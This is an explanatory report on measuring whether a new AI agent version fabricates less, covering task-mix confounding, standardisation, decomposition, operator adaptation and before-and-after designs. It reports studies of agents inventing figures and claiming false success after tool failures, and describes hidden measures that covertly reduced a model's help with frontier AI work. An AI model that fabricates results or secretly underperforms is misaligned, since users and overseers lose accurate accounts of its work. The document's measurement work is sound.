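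Saving these items once per session is not always enough. In April 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that had changed the text of tool definitions mid-session. The week before, it fixed one that could show a different session's model in the status line, so the server's response is a safer source for the model identifier than the screen. Claude Code also had nine releases between 13 and 18 April, so recording only the month would not identify the harness version.

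The effort value needs a second check because a service between the company and the model may not pass it on. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, ignored one of the standard effort settings for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026. A harness could have requested high effort and logged "high" while the model ran at its default. If token counts don't change when the setting does, the setting may not be reaching the model.

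These records would have shown two of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem, one as a different effort value and the other as a different prompt hash. The third, a bug that deleted reasoning, would have changed neither value, but it would have been visible in the full requests, which told the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. Logging complete requests and responses is therefore better where privacy and storage allow, and Claude Code has been able to do this since 16 April. Accurate times also help, because a provider may explain a problem weeks after it began, and the company can then mark the affected sessions.

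Even a complete record contains only what passed between the company and the provider. The returned identifier is the provider's own label, and the company can't inspect the weights, their numerical precision or any hidden processing. Routing services also put another company in between, because they pass requests on to separate hosting providers. Higton, Tucker and Barrie sent the same classification tasks through OpenRouter to eight models at 33 hosting providers, and concluded that choosing an open model and setting the temperature to zero does not make results reproducible. The company can log the hosting provider's name, but not how that provider runs the model.

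Anthropic briefly used hidden measures of this kind in Fable 5. They were meant to make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, according to its original system card, quoted by Willison in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Users could not see when the measures were active, and no other model took over. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After criticism, Anthropic replaced them with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Until then, an affected session would have had the same model identifier, effort value and prompt hash as an unaffected one.

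If the company's records for the two versions match in everything except the model identifier, the company can attribute a difference in fabrication rates to version B as the provider served it during those weeks. To attribute the difference to the weights, it would have to rely on the provider's word that nothing else changed. Behaviour can also drift for unexplained reasons under an unchanged model name.

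## Differences in the tasks each version received

Two versions can run with identical settings and still receive different tasks, because the analysts decide what to ask. The fourth premise of the inference is that the tasks were comparable, and a complete log of prompts and effort values can't establish that.

### Why the mix changes when the model does

The mix of tasks can change for reasons connected with the switch between versions, and the company can't treat such a change as chance variation, as it could with random drift. People may give harder work to a model they believe is stronger. Projects also move through phases, so a team that spent March reconciling two reporting systems may need only simple look-ups in April, after the new model has arrived. If both versions stay available, analysts can choose between them for each task, perhaps sending quick questions to the faster one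 and awkward questions to the other. Transluce's sessions had a similar problem because the models in them had done different work.

In the company's case, suppose reviewers label every session as routine or hard, and both versions fabricate in 2% of routine sessions and 10% of hard ones. Version A happened to be in use during a difficult project.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sessions | 4 of 200 (2%) | 7 of 350 (2%) |
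| Hard sessions | 20 of 200 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| All sessions | 24 of 400 (6%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |

The bottom row is the company's original result. The versions fabricate at the same rate on each kind of task, so the difference in that row comes entirely from the task mix, which is a confounder.

The difference in tasks can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose version B halved both rates, to 1% on routine sessions and 5% on hard ones, but analysts trusted it with 300 hard sessions and only 100 routine ones. It would fabricate in 16 of 400 sessions, or 4%, so the overall rate would have fallen by only a third even though it halved on both kinds of work.

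### How much the situation can matter

The 2% and 10% figures are invented, but Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) produced a gap of similar importance in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by changing only what a tool returned. They gave four models 27 tasks, three times each, and interfered with the same tool at the same point every time. The tool returned a misleading partial result in one condition, a valid but empty result in another, and an explicit denial in the third.

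Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a denial. The models and tasks were the same, so the content of one reply could more than double the rate. If the company's database had returned truncated tables while version A was in use and had refused the same queries after the switch, fabrication after a failure might have halved even if version B was no less prone to fabricate.

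However, some of that gap may be due to honest errors. Kaynar and colleagues compared final answers with the correct ones and counted any wrong or unsupported value as fabricated. A wrong total that an agent calculated from an incomplete table has some basis in the record, so the record-based definition could exclude it from the count of fabrications.

The effect also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs after partial data and in none after a denial, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% and 33%, respectively. A company comparing these two models would find a gap of 12 points if its tools mostly returned partial data and 33 points if they mostly returned denials.

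### Worse on every kind of task, better overall

A change in the mix of tasks can also reverse a comparison. In this variation, version A's results are the same as before, but version B received almost entirely routine tasks.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sessions | 4 of 200 (2.0%) | 9 of 380 (2.4%) |
| Hard sessions | 20 of 200 (10.0%) | 3 of 20 (15.0%) |
| All sessions | 24 of 400 (6.0%) | 12 of 400 (3.0%) |

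Version B has a higher fabrication rate than version A on both routine and hard work, but its overall rate is half of version A's. This is because the overall rate is an average weighted by the number of sessions. Hard work makes up half of version A's sessions, with a fabrication rate of 10%, but only a twentieth of version B's, with a rate of 15%.

People who study death rates have known about this since the nineteenth century. *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)* (Curtin and Klein, 1995), a guide from the US National Center for Health Statistics, illustrates it with two invented communities of 10,000 people. Community A's death rate is 10 per 1,000 lower than community B's in each of three age groups. Yet A's overall rate is 50 per 1,000 and B's is 40, because 60% of A's residents are 65 or over, compared with 10% of B's.

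### Giving both versions the same mix

Direct standardisation, the remedy that Curtin and Klein describe, asks what each version's overall rate would be if both had received the same mix of work. The company chooses a standard mix, multiplies each version's rate in a category by that category's standard share, and adds up the results:

standardised rate = Σ (standard share of the category × version's rate in the category)

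Σ means a sum over all the categories. In the first example, reweighting version A's results to version B's task mix (87.5% routine and 12.5% hard) gives a rate of 0.875 × 2% + 0.125 × 10% = 3%, the same as version B's, so the apparent improvement disappears.

In the reversal, the size of the adjusted difference depends on the standard.

| Standard mix | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
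| Version A's mix (50% hard) | 6.0% | 8.7% | +2.7 points |
| Both sets of sessions combined (27.5% hard) | 4.2% | 5.8% | +1.6 points |
| Version B's mix (5% hard) | 2.4% | 3.0% | +0.6 points |

Version B does worse on every line, but each line applies to a slightly different question. The model effect concerns the sessions version B actually handled, so version B's task mix is the right standard for estimating it. The first line is more useful to a manager who expects half of next quarter's work to be hard.

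Curtin and Klein stress that an adjusted rate is useful only for comparison. The actual number of sessions with fabrications that reached the analysts after the switch is still 12 in 400. Both versions' rates must also be adjusted to the same standard, so the company can't compare its adjusted 5.8% with another organisation's figure unless both used the same categories and shares.

### Splitting the difference into a rate part and a mix part

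Standardisation gives the company two comparable rates. It may also want to know how much of the original three-point fall came from the mix. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for this in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out its simplest form, which in the company's terms is:

rate part = Σ [(A's share + B's share) ÷ 2] × (B's rate − A's rate)

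mix part = Σ [(A's rate + B's rate) ÷ 2] × (B's share − A's share)

The rate part holds the mix at the average of the two mixes and lets only the rates change. The mix part holds the rates at their averages and lets only the shares change. The two parts add up exactly to the observed difference.

In the reversal, routine work has an average share of 72.5% and version B's rate on it is 0.37 points higher, which contributes about 0.27 points. Hard work has an average share of 27.5% and version B's rate on it is 5 points higher, which contributes about 1.38 points. The rate part is therefore about +1.6 points. For the mix part, the routine share rises by 45 percentage points at an average rate of 2.18%, which adds 0.98 points. The hard share falls by the same amount at an average rate of 12.5%, which subtracts 5.63 points. The mix part is therefore about −4.6 points.

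| | Rate part | Mix part | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates (first example) | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Reversal | +1.6 | −4.6 | −3.0 |

Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024) warn in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa* that only the total of the mix part is meaningful. It would be wrong to report that routine sessions added one point to the rate and hard sessions subtracted 5.6, because the shares must sum to 100% and neither can change alone. The rates for routine and hard sessions can change independently, so the company can say that most of the rate part comes from hard sessions.

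Kitagawa also had a three-part decomposition, which keeps the joint effect of the two changes separate. Starting from version A's mix and rates, changing only the rates adds 2.7 points, changing only the mix removes 3.6, and the interaction removes another 2.1. The two-part decomposition splits the interaction equally between rates and mix, which is convenient but has no deeper justification. If the interaction is large, the company should show all three parts.

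Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the rates and shares in each category. A company could therefore let outsiders check its decomposition without showing them any sessions.

The parts can also have opposite signs in real data. In *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021*, Kniffka, Schöley and colleagues (2025) found that Latvia's stillbirth rate fell by 1.22 per 1,000 births even though its mothers were getting older, which raises the risk. The change in ages alone would have increased the rate by 0.33, but falling rates within age groups reduced it by 1.55, so the overall fall was smaller than the improvement within age groups. In Cyprus, the rate rose by about 1 per 1,000, and the change in ages accounted for 0.85 of that rise.

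### Adjusted figures are less certain

Adjustment often makes an estimate less precise because it gives more weight to categories with few sessions. The variance of a standardised rate is the sum, across categories, of each category's variance times the square of its standard share. In the reversal, using the combined mix, the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from roughly −3 to +6 points. About 80% of the variance comes from version B's 20 hard sessions, three of which contained a fabrication.

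The company therefore couldn't conclude that version B is worse, only that the apparent improvement had no support after adjusting for the task mix. The first example has the same limitation. Its adjusted difference is exactly zero, but the interval extends about 3.4 points in each direction, so the fabrication rate could still have halved.

Curtin and Klein suggest, as a very rough guideline, calculating an adjusted rate only when there are at least 25 deaths in total. Version A had 24 sessions with fabrications and version B had 12, so both fall below that number.

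### When the average hides opposite effects

The discussion so far has assumed that version B is better on both kinds of work, worse on both, or equal on both. If it is better on one and worse on the other, the adjusted difference can be positive or negative depending on the task mix used as the standard, and a single figure may not describe either kind of work.

Arjmandi (2026) found a similar pattern in *Harness or Model?*, which compared Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK with deepagents, a harness that works with models from several providers. Both harnesses ran Claude Opus 4.8, which attempted 80 programming tasks twice with each. It solved 48.8% with the Claude Agent SDK and 50.0% with deepagents, a 1.25-point difference that could easily be chance.

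The tasks came from two sources. On 61 tasks taken from the company's private code repositories, Anthropic's harness solved 9.0 points fewer than deepagents. On 19 programming-contest problems, it solved 23.7 points more. Weighting the two differences by their shares of the 80 tasks gives about −1.25:

(61 ÷ 80) × (−9.0) + (19 ÷ 80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25

The near-tie therefore depends partly on how many contest problems were in the set. If the two differences stayed the same, Anthropic's harness would lead by about 7 points with an even split and fall behind if contest problems made up less than about 27.5% of the work. How the tasks were chosen also matters, because Arjmandi deliberately included every task on which Anthropic's harness and model had a different result from OpenAI's in an earlier screening. These tasks made up 30% of the 80, compared with 9.4% of the full collection.

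The results suggest opposite effects but don't establish them. Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results, and the interval for the contest problems runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points. A test that shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks produced a gap that large only 0.3% of the time, but Arjmandi could have divided the tasks in other ways. With GPT-5.5, both harnesses solved every contest problem and did about equally well on the repository tasks. The study varied the harness and measured solved tasks, so it provides evidence about how averages behave but doesn't directly measure fabrication.

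When a difference in rates changes direction from one category to another, Curtin and Klein advise leaving the rates unadjusted and comparing them category by category. They cite Kitagawa's finding that in 1960 white men under 40 had lower death rates in metropolitan counties of the United States than in other counties, while those over 40 had higher ones. If version B fabricated less in reconciliations but more in look-ups, the company would do best to publish both comparisons so that each team can use the one that applies to its work.

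### The 2023 dispute over prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One of its tests was central to an early public argument about whether a model had got worse. The test asked whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17077, was prime, and all 500 were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

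All 500 numbers in the paper's test were prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The paper had seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 had declined.

They tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The numbers were in the same range as the original ones and had no factor below 30, so the last digit would not reveal that they were composite. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

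If each version's guesses didn't depend on the number, a version that answers "prime" 97.6% of the time would score 97.6% on primes and 2.4% on composites, and one that answers "prime" 2.4% of the time would have those scores reversed. Both would score 50% on a balanced test. If the original test had contained only composites, the same change in GPT-4 would have looked like a large improvement.

Both versions received identical questions, but the study used results from one category of question to measure a skill that involves two. Chen and colleagues revised the study in August, after the critique. A company could make a similar mistake if it reviewed only reconciliations, because they seemed the riskiest sessions, and then described the result as version B's fabrication rate on all its work.

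The dispute also shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to fabrication. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an answer in which the March version of GPT-4 listed the factors it needed to check and wrote that none divided the number, with no sign that it had tried any. The conclusion was correct even though the check was apparently invented. They admit that the line between doing such a check and pretending to is unclear when a model doesn't write out the remainders. The June version got nearly every answer wrong, but it might have had fewer invented checks because its replies averaged 3.8 characters, down from 821.2, which left little room to describe one.

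### What adjustment can't repair

Standardisation adjusts only for differences that the company's categories capture. Version A might have received the worst reconciliations in the "hard" category while version B received ones that were only tedious, and weighting the two categories would not reveal this difference.

Suppose that the company compares only sessions where a tool failed, that three quarters of version A's failures returned partial data and the rest were denials, and that version B had the opposite proportions. At the rates in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, version A would fabricate in 30.4% of these sessions and version B in 20.8%, even though the model had not changed, so the category "tool failed" would be too broad for a fair comparison.

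Narrower task categories help only while each one contains enough sessions. Dividing 24 sessions with fabrications among a dozen kinds of task leaves about two in each, and some kinds will probably have appeared under only one version. If version B never received a hard request, its fabrication rate on hard work can't be calculated. Merging hard and routine sessions would fill the gap in the table, but the comparison would again mix different kinds of work. It is more honest to compare the versions on routine work alone and make no claim about the rest.

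Reviewers can also bias the difficulty labels. After reading a session full of failed queries and an invented total, they will be tempted to call the request hard. Fabrication then makes a session more likely to be labelled "hard", so adjusting for difficulty removes part of the difference in fabrication it was meant to isolate. Reviewers should label each request before they see the agent's work and without knowing which version received it.

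Adjusting for something the version itself changed is a more serious mistake. The first table could instead divide sessions into short and long, with the same fabrication rates of 2% and 10%. Version A would have 200 short sessions and 200 long ones, and version B would have 350 and 50. As before, the rate part would be zero and the mix part −3 points. But if both versions received equivalent requests, and version B's sessions were shorter because it needed fewer steps to finish them, then the new model caused the entire improvement by avoiding the long sessions in which fabrications are common. Adjusting for session length would wrongly put the model's effect at zero.

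Likewise, adjusting for the number of tool failures is fair only if the version did not cause them, and the decomposition can't show whether it did. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applies Kitagawa's method to differences between women and men, describes the decomposition as arithmetic that does not by itself identify a mechanism.

Comparing only the sessions where a tool failed can also be unfair to the better version. Suppose version A's queries fail on both easy and difficult requests, while version B's fail only on difficult ones. Version B's failed sessions are then harder on average, so it could have a higher fabrication rate among them even if it was less likely than version A to invent an answer on any given request where both versions' queries failed.

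A workable rule is to adjust only for factors settled before the model wrote anything, such as the wording of the opening request, the tables it concerns and the team that sent it. Session length, retries, tool failures and the analyst's follow-up questions come later, so the version may have influenced any of them. The company can still report these as possible explanations of how version B lowered the rate.

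Even the opening request may depend on the version if analysts choose what to ask based on which model they expect to answer. Replaying old requests or randomly assigning new ones to versions would prevent this. If the company does neither, it has to find out who was using the agent and what else had changed by the time version B was deployed.

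## Changes in the operators and over time

The fifth premise of the inference is that the operators and the period were comparable. In a before-and-after comparison, neither can be exactly the same. By the time version B arrives, the analysts have had more practice with the agent, and whatever else happens in the company after the switch affects only version B's record.

### How operators alter the rate

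With practice, analysts write better requests. Someone who used to ask for "the March figure" learns to name the table and the dates, so fewer queries fail and the agent has fewer occasions to invent a missing number. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) found a similar adjustment among users of the image generator Midjourney, whose prompts drifted towards wording that the model handles more easily.

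Analysts also check a version more closely when they distrust it. If an analyst interrupts a session as soon as a query fails, the agent never writes the report in which it might have invented a figure. But asking "did you really run that?" gives the agent another chance to make a false claim. If the company counted complaints from analysts instead of having reviewers read sessions, closer checking would raise the count even if the agent behaved the same.

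Analysts give a trusted version harder work and also supervise it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more relaxed from the start, which could explain some of this.

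Supervision also depends on who the operators are. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, but the results suggest that a few analysts joining or leaving around the switch could noticeably change how closely people watch the agent.

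Operators also add instructions after an incident. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which 78% of developers reported changing their agent's rules to correct its errors, most often by adding a prohibition. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a system that adds a rule whenever a reviewer's accepted comment identifies a general type of mistake. The rule goes into a file that every later session loads, so version B starts with all the rules that version A's mistakes produced.

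According to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), earlier studies found that instructions accumulate in the files Claude Code reads, while most rule files for Cursor, another coding tool, don't change after they are first written. Operators can also remove instructions when they move to a new model. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

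The hashes described earlier would reveal an edited system prompt. They would miss an analyst who starts ending every request with "don't guess".

### Which changes are confounders

The same change in the operators' behaviour can be either a confounder or a consequence of the upgrade, depending on why it happened. It is a confounder if it would have happened even if version A had stayed, and a consequence if it happened because version B arrived.

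| Change | Confounder if | Consequence if |
|---|---|---|
| Better requests | Analysts were improving with practice anyway | Version B makes good use of detail, so they supply more |
| Closer checking | An unrelated audit began that month | Analysts distrust an unfamiliar version |
| More delegation | A deadline left less time for supervision | Version B's early results were good |
| New instructions | An incident under version A led to a rule just before the switch | Version B has a habit that needs a rule |

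A manager who wants the total effect of the upgrade needs to remove only the confounders, but estimating the model effect requires accounting for the factors in both columns.

If the company emails its analysts about a better model, some will change how they work before they have seen any of its answers. That change is an effect of the upgrade but not of version B's behaviour, and the same email about an unchanged model might have had the same result.

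Dates can settle some cases. If analysts' requests became more specific two weeks before anyone heard about version B, the upgrade can't have caused the change.

### How much the wording of a request can matter

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested what models report after a tool fails. They wrote 100 tasks, each with a request and a record of the failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. The model read both and replied to the user. A person then decided whether the reply contained a *false success*, meaning an unsupported claim that an unavailable action or task had succeeded.

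One of the five kinds of request was neutral, and the others pressured the model by stressing urgency, mentioning an expected answer, forcing a choice or asking it to conceal the failure. When the first three models tested had no special instructions about failures, the false-success rate was 85.0% for forced-choice requests and near zero for neutral requests and those that stressed urgency or mentioned an expected answer.

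At those rates, a modest change in the analysts' habits could produce the counts in the example. Suppose that while version A was in use, a tool failed on 28 forced-choice requests, such as "Did more than 400 orders ship late, yes or no?" At a fabrication rate of 85%, we would expect about 24 fabrications. If the analysts then learned to ask more open questions, and a tool failed on only 14 forced-choice requests under version B, we would expect about 12 at the same rate.

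Each of the five kinds of request had its own 20 scenarios, rather than the same scenarios reworded, so the experiment doesn't show that wording alone caused the gap between near zero and 85%. The forced-choice scenarios may have been more tempting for other reasons. Those reasons are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, but the results don't show how much the wording contributed.

Their evidence on added instructions is stronger because they tested every instruction on the same 100 scenarios. Across six models, the false-success rate was 22.8% with no added instruction. It fell to 9.3% when the prompt told the model not to claim anything it had not observed, and to 0.8% when the model had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action. One person's labels decided each case, and they report no check on whether a second person would agree.

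The plain instruction also changed which model looked better.

| | No special instruction | Told not to make unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% |

A company that moved from Nemotron to Sonnet without the instruction would see more false successes after tool failures. If someone had added the instruction in the same week, the rate would fall from 26.5% to 3.0%, and the company would probably credit the new model.

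### How one experiment divided a gain between the model and its users

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment to measure how much of the benefit of upgrading an image generation model came from its users. Their paper, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, first circulated in 2024 as *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*. They analysed 1,893 participants, each randomly assigned to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts automatically. Participants did not know which model they had. Each saw a target image and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it, with a bonus for the best results.

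The researchers scored each generated image by its similarity to the target. Participants with DALL-E 3 (without the rewriting) scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers later ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows the average score relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

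| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produced 51% of the gain (0.0084). Jahani and colleagues attribute the other 49% to users adapting their prompts.

That split depends on the order of the steps. If the prompts change first and the model second, better prompts add only 0.0020, which could easily be chance, and the new model adds the remaining 0.0144, or 88%. The longer prompts helped only a model that could follow them. Both figures are correct. The 88% is the closest counterpart here to the model effect defined earlier, because that effect concerns the requests version B actually received. The 51% is the better guide to what happens if people keep writing prompts as they did before.

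Because Jahani and colleagues assigned the models at random, the difference in prompts was caused by the model and was not a confounder. The company can't be sure of this for its analysts' prompts. The experiment covers only one upgrade and one task, and image similarity is very different from fabrication. But it does show that people can adapt quickly. Participants had only 25 minutes, so the company can't assume that its first week with version B is free of adaptation.

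### Why one switch date is one event

The company switched from version A to version B only once, so all 400 of A's sessions came before the switch and all 400 of B's came after. If a new reporting system went live on the same day, or the quarter ended, reading more sessions from those weeks would not show which change was responsible for a difference in fabrication rates.

Even without an obvious event, the fabrication rate may drift from week to week as projects, data sources and people change. Suppose that these changes make the weekly rate vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, on top of sampling error. With four weeks on each side of the switch, each four-week average has an extra variance of 1.5² ÷ 4, so

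standard error = √(1.46² + 1.5² ÷ 4 + 1.5² ÷ 4) ≈ 1.8 points

Accounting for weekly variation widens the 95% interval for the fall in the fabrication rate from 0.1–5.9 percentage points to about −0.5 to 6.5. Even if the company read unlimited sessions from the same eight weeks, that variation would remain, and the interval would still run from about 0.9 to 5.1.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats the weeks as independent. An unreliable database or an inexperienced team can affect a whole month. If each four-week period has a single deviation shared by all its weeks, the interval is about −2 to 8. Unlimited sessions would only narrow it to roughly −1 to 7, because the company would still effectively have one observation of each version.

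The company would have to estimate the weekly variation from version A's history, which takes time. With 100 sessions a week and a rate of 6%, sampling error alone gives weekly rates a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The drift raises it to about 2.8, a difference too small to detect in a few weeks.

### How much rates move under one model

In August 2026, the rate at which Claude Opus 5 repeated a wrong tool result halved in four days without a change of version. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports a test that asked the model for the colour code of an invented item. In one condition, a tool result stated a wrong code, which the model could repeat or decline to use. The model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials on 9 August and 7 of 24 on 13 August, with the same model name and settings.

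Chance is a plausible explanation for a change in samples that small. One test gives a p-value of 0.080, and another, which allows for the combinations of codes used, gives 0.021. Bronder chose both tests after seeing the results. He could not identify a cause, but possible causes include sampling, the new item names in the second run and an unannounced change in how Anthropic served the model. Under the record-based definition, repeating a code from a tool result is not a fabrication, so Bronder's results are evidence only that a model's error rate on a narrow task may change over time.

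OpenAI has much larger samples. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is the paper behind the study of 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Across its categories of misbehaviour, it compares how much weekly rates varied while a single model was deployed with how much rates changed from one deployment to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median variation between successive deployments, but above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger.

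For a typical category, the change after a release was no larger than ChatGPT's users might have seen while the model stayed the same, but the largest changes tended to come between models. A small before-and-after difference when the model is switched is therefore weak evidence of a model effect, while a large one is harder to dismiss as drift.

The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during deployments, so some of the variation "within one model" probably came from the harness. Weekly rates of rare misbehaviour are also noisy. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, so if they were spread evenly, a category with 10 cases per 100,000 would have appeared only once or twice a week.

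Changes between deployments can also differ a lot by type of fabrication. In the same paper, misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to about 207 with GPT-5.4, while fabricated facts rose from about 268 to 322. The comparison of weekly variation left out GPT-5.4, so it can't be used to judge either increase directly, but ordinary drift is a far more plausible explanation for the rise in fabricated facts than for the tripling in tool-result fabrications.

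### Three updates to an interviewing agent

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about two weeks apart, using a checklist of issues such as interruptions, delays and sound quality. They also flagged critical failures. The study measures reliability, not fabrication, but its design is close to the company's.

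The firm updated the agent three times during the study. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before each update with the two after it.

| Date | Main changes | Checklist score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | New voice model, new speech component, rewritten prompt | +0.20 standard deviations | +4.7 points |
| 16 July | Another voice model, routing, shorter prompt | No change | −0.8 points |
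| 29 July | Fixes for lost connections, a question tracker | +0.12 standard deviations | −0.7 points |

After the April update, the agent did better on the checklist and worse on critical failures. No one could attribute either change to the voice model alone, because the firm replaced two other components on the same day.

Ignoring the number of events also makes the April result look stronger. The p-value for the improvement in the checklist score is 0.008 when every recording is treated as independent and 0.29 when the four batches are the units. Zhang and Esposito warn that no test based on four batches is reliable, and they compare only the sizes of the changes.

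The largest jump in the checklist score, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the latest update. The firm's change log doesn't explain it. The April update may have taken time to show its full effect, someone may have changed a setting without logging it, or the supplier may have changed the model without changing its name. The candidates were also changing. If the firm had switched models in the last week of May, people would almost certainly have attributed the jump to the new model.

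Changes in the reviewers nearly hid the improvement. A second regular reviewer joined on 21 May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw average therefore stayed flat from March to August, although the adjusted score rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. No single correction for strictness would have worked, because the reviewer who was harsher on the checklist flagged fewer critical failures (2.0%, compared with 5.0% for the other reviewer).

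Zhang and Esposito could make the adjustment because the first reviewer scored recordings in every batch. If she had left when the second arrived, they could not have told whether the new reviewer was stricter or the agent was worse. If the company can't keep all its reviewers across the switch, it should keep at least one.

### Looking at the trend before the switch

Models have clear release dates, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using them to compare agents' work before and after a new version. An interrupted time series improves on a simple comparison by using many measurements on each side. The analyst estimates the level and trend before the switch, extends them past it, and compares the projection with what happened:

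rate in week t = starting level + trend × t + jump at the switch + change in trend × weeks since the switch + error

Suppose that the company reviewed 100 sessions a week and found these numbers of sessions with fabrications:

| | First week | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 24 of 400 |
| Version B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 of 400 |

The totals are the same as in the original example, but the entire drop in the fabrication rate came before version B was deployed. Perhaps the analysts were learning to write better requests. Anyone who compared the totals would credit the new model with this earlier improvement.

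Version A's rate was falling by two points a week, so projecting it in a straight line gives 1% in version B's first week and a negative rate after that. Compared with this projection, version B appears to have made fabrication worse, which is no more believable than the original claim. Each weekly figure also has a sampling error of about two points, so four weeks can't establish a trend. The company needs a longer history, and it has to judge whether the trend would have continued, levelled off or reversed, because the method depends on that judgement.

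It also assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the switch and that the reviewers counted the same way throughout. The error term also needs care, because neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other, as sessions from one project do.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in its study of Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the time the agent worked before stopping) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed. But people don't all adopt a model on its release date, which would smooth out some of the jumps. From mid-January, turns became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday, so changes among users could alter the trend without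 any change of model.

Operators may contribute to a sudden jump as well as to the gradual change afterwards, since participants in the image experiment adapted within minutes. The speed of a change is therefore an unreliable way to separate their effect from the model's.

### Comparing with a group that did not switch

A comparison group helps with events that affect everyone. Suppose that the 800 sessions in the example came from the sales team and that the finance team kept version A throughout. Reviewers find fabrication in 24 of finance's 400 sessions before the switch date and 20 of 400 after it, a fall of one point with no new model. The estimate for version B is then

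(6% − 3%) − (6% − 5%) = 2 points

This is a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that, without the switch, sales would also have improved by one point. That assumption is doubtful if the teams do different work, or if sales got the new model first because the team had just had a bad month. The estimate also assumes that the switch did not affect finance. If sales analysts pass on what they learn about writing requests, finance's rate will fall too, and the comparison will understate the total effect of the upgrade.

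The extra group adds its own sampling error. Here the interval for the two-point difference runs from about −2 to 6 points, and it does not account for events that affect only one team.

Zhang and Esposito used another series from the same company in this way. From May to September, candidates' support tickets about interviews did not clearly fall, but tickets about technical issues grew, so interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical ones. Reading this as an improvement assumes that whatever increased technical tickets would otherwise have increased interview tickets equally. The number of interview tickets per interview also fell, by 7% a month, which makes the direction more credible.

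A comparison group is not a good control if it has already received the change being studied. The interviewing agent also ran in a test environment, but that was a poor control because the firm sent its changes there before releasing them. The company would have the same problem if it used finance as the comparison group and finance had been trying out version B for a month before the switch.

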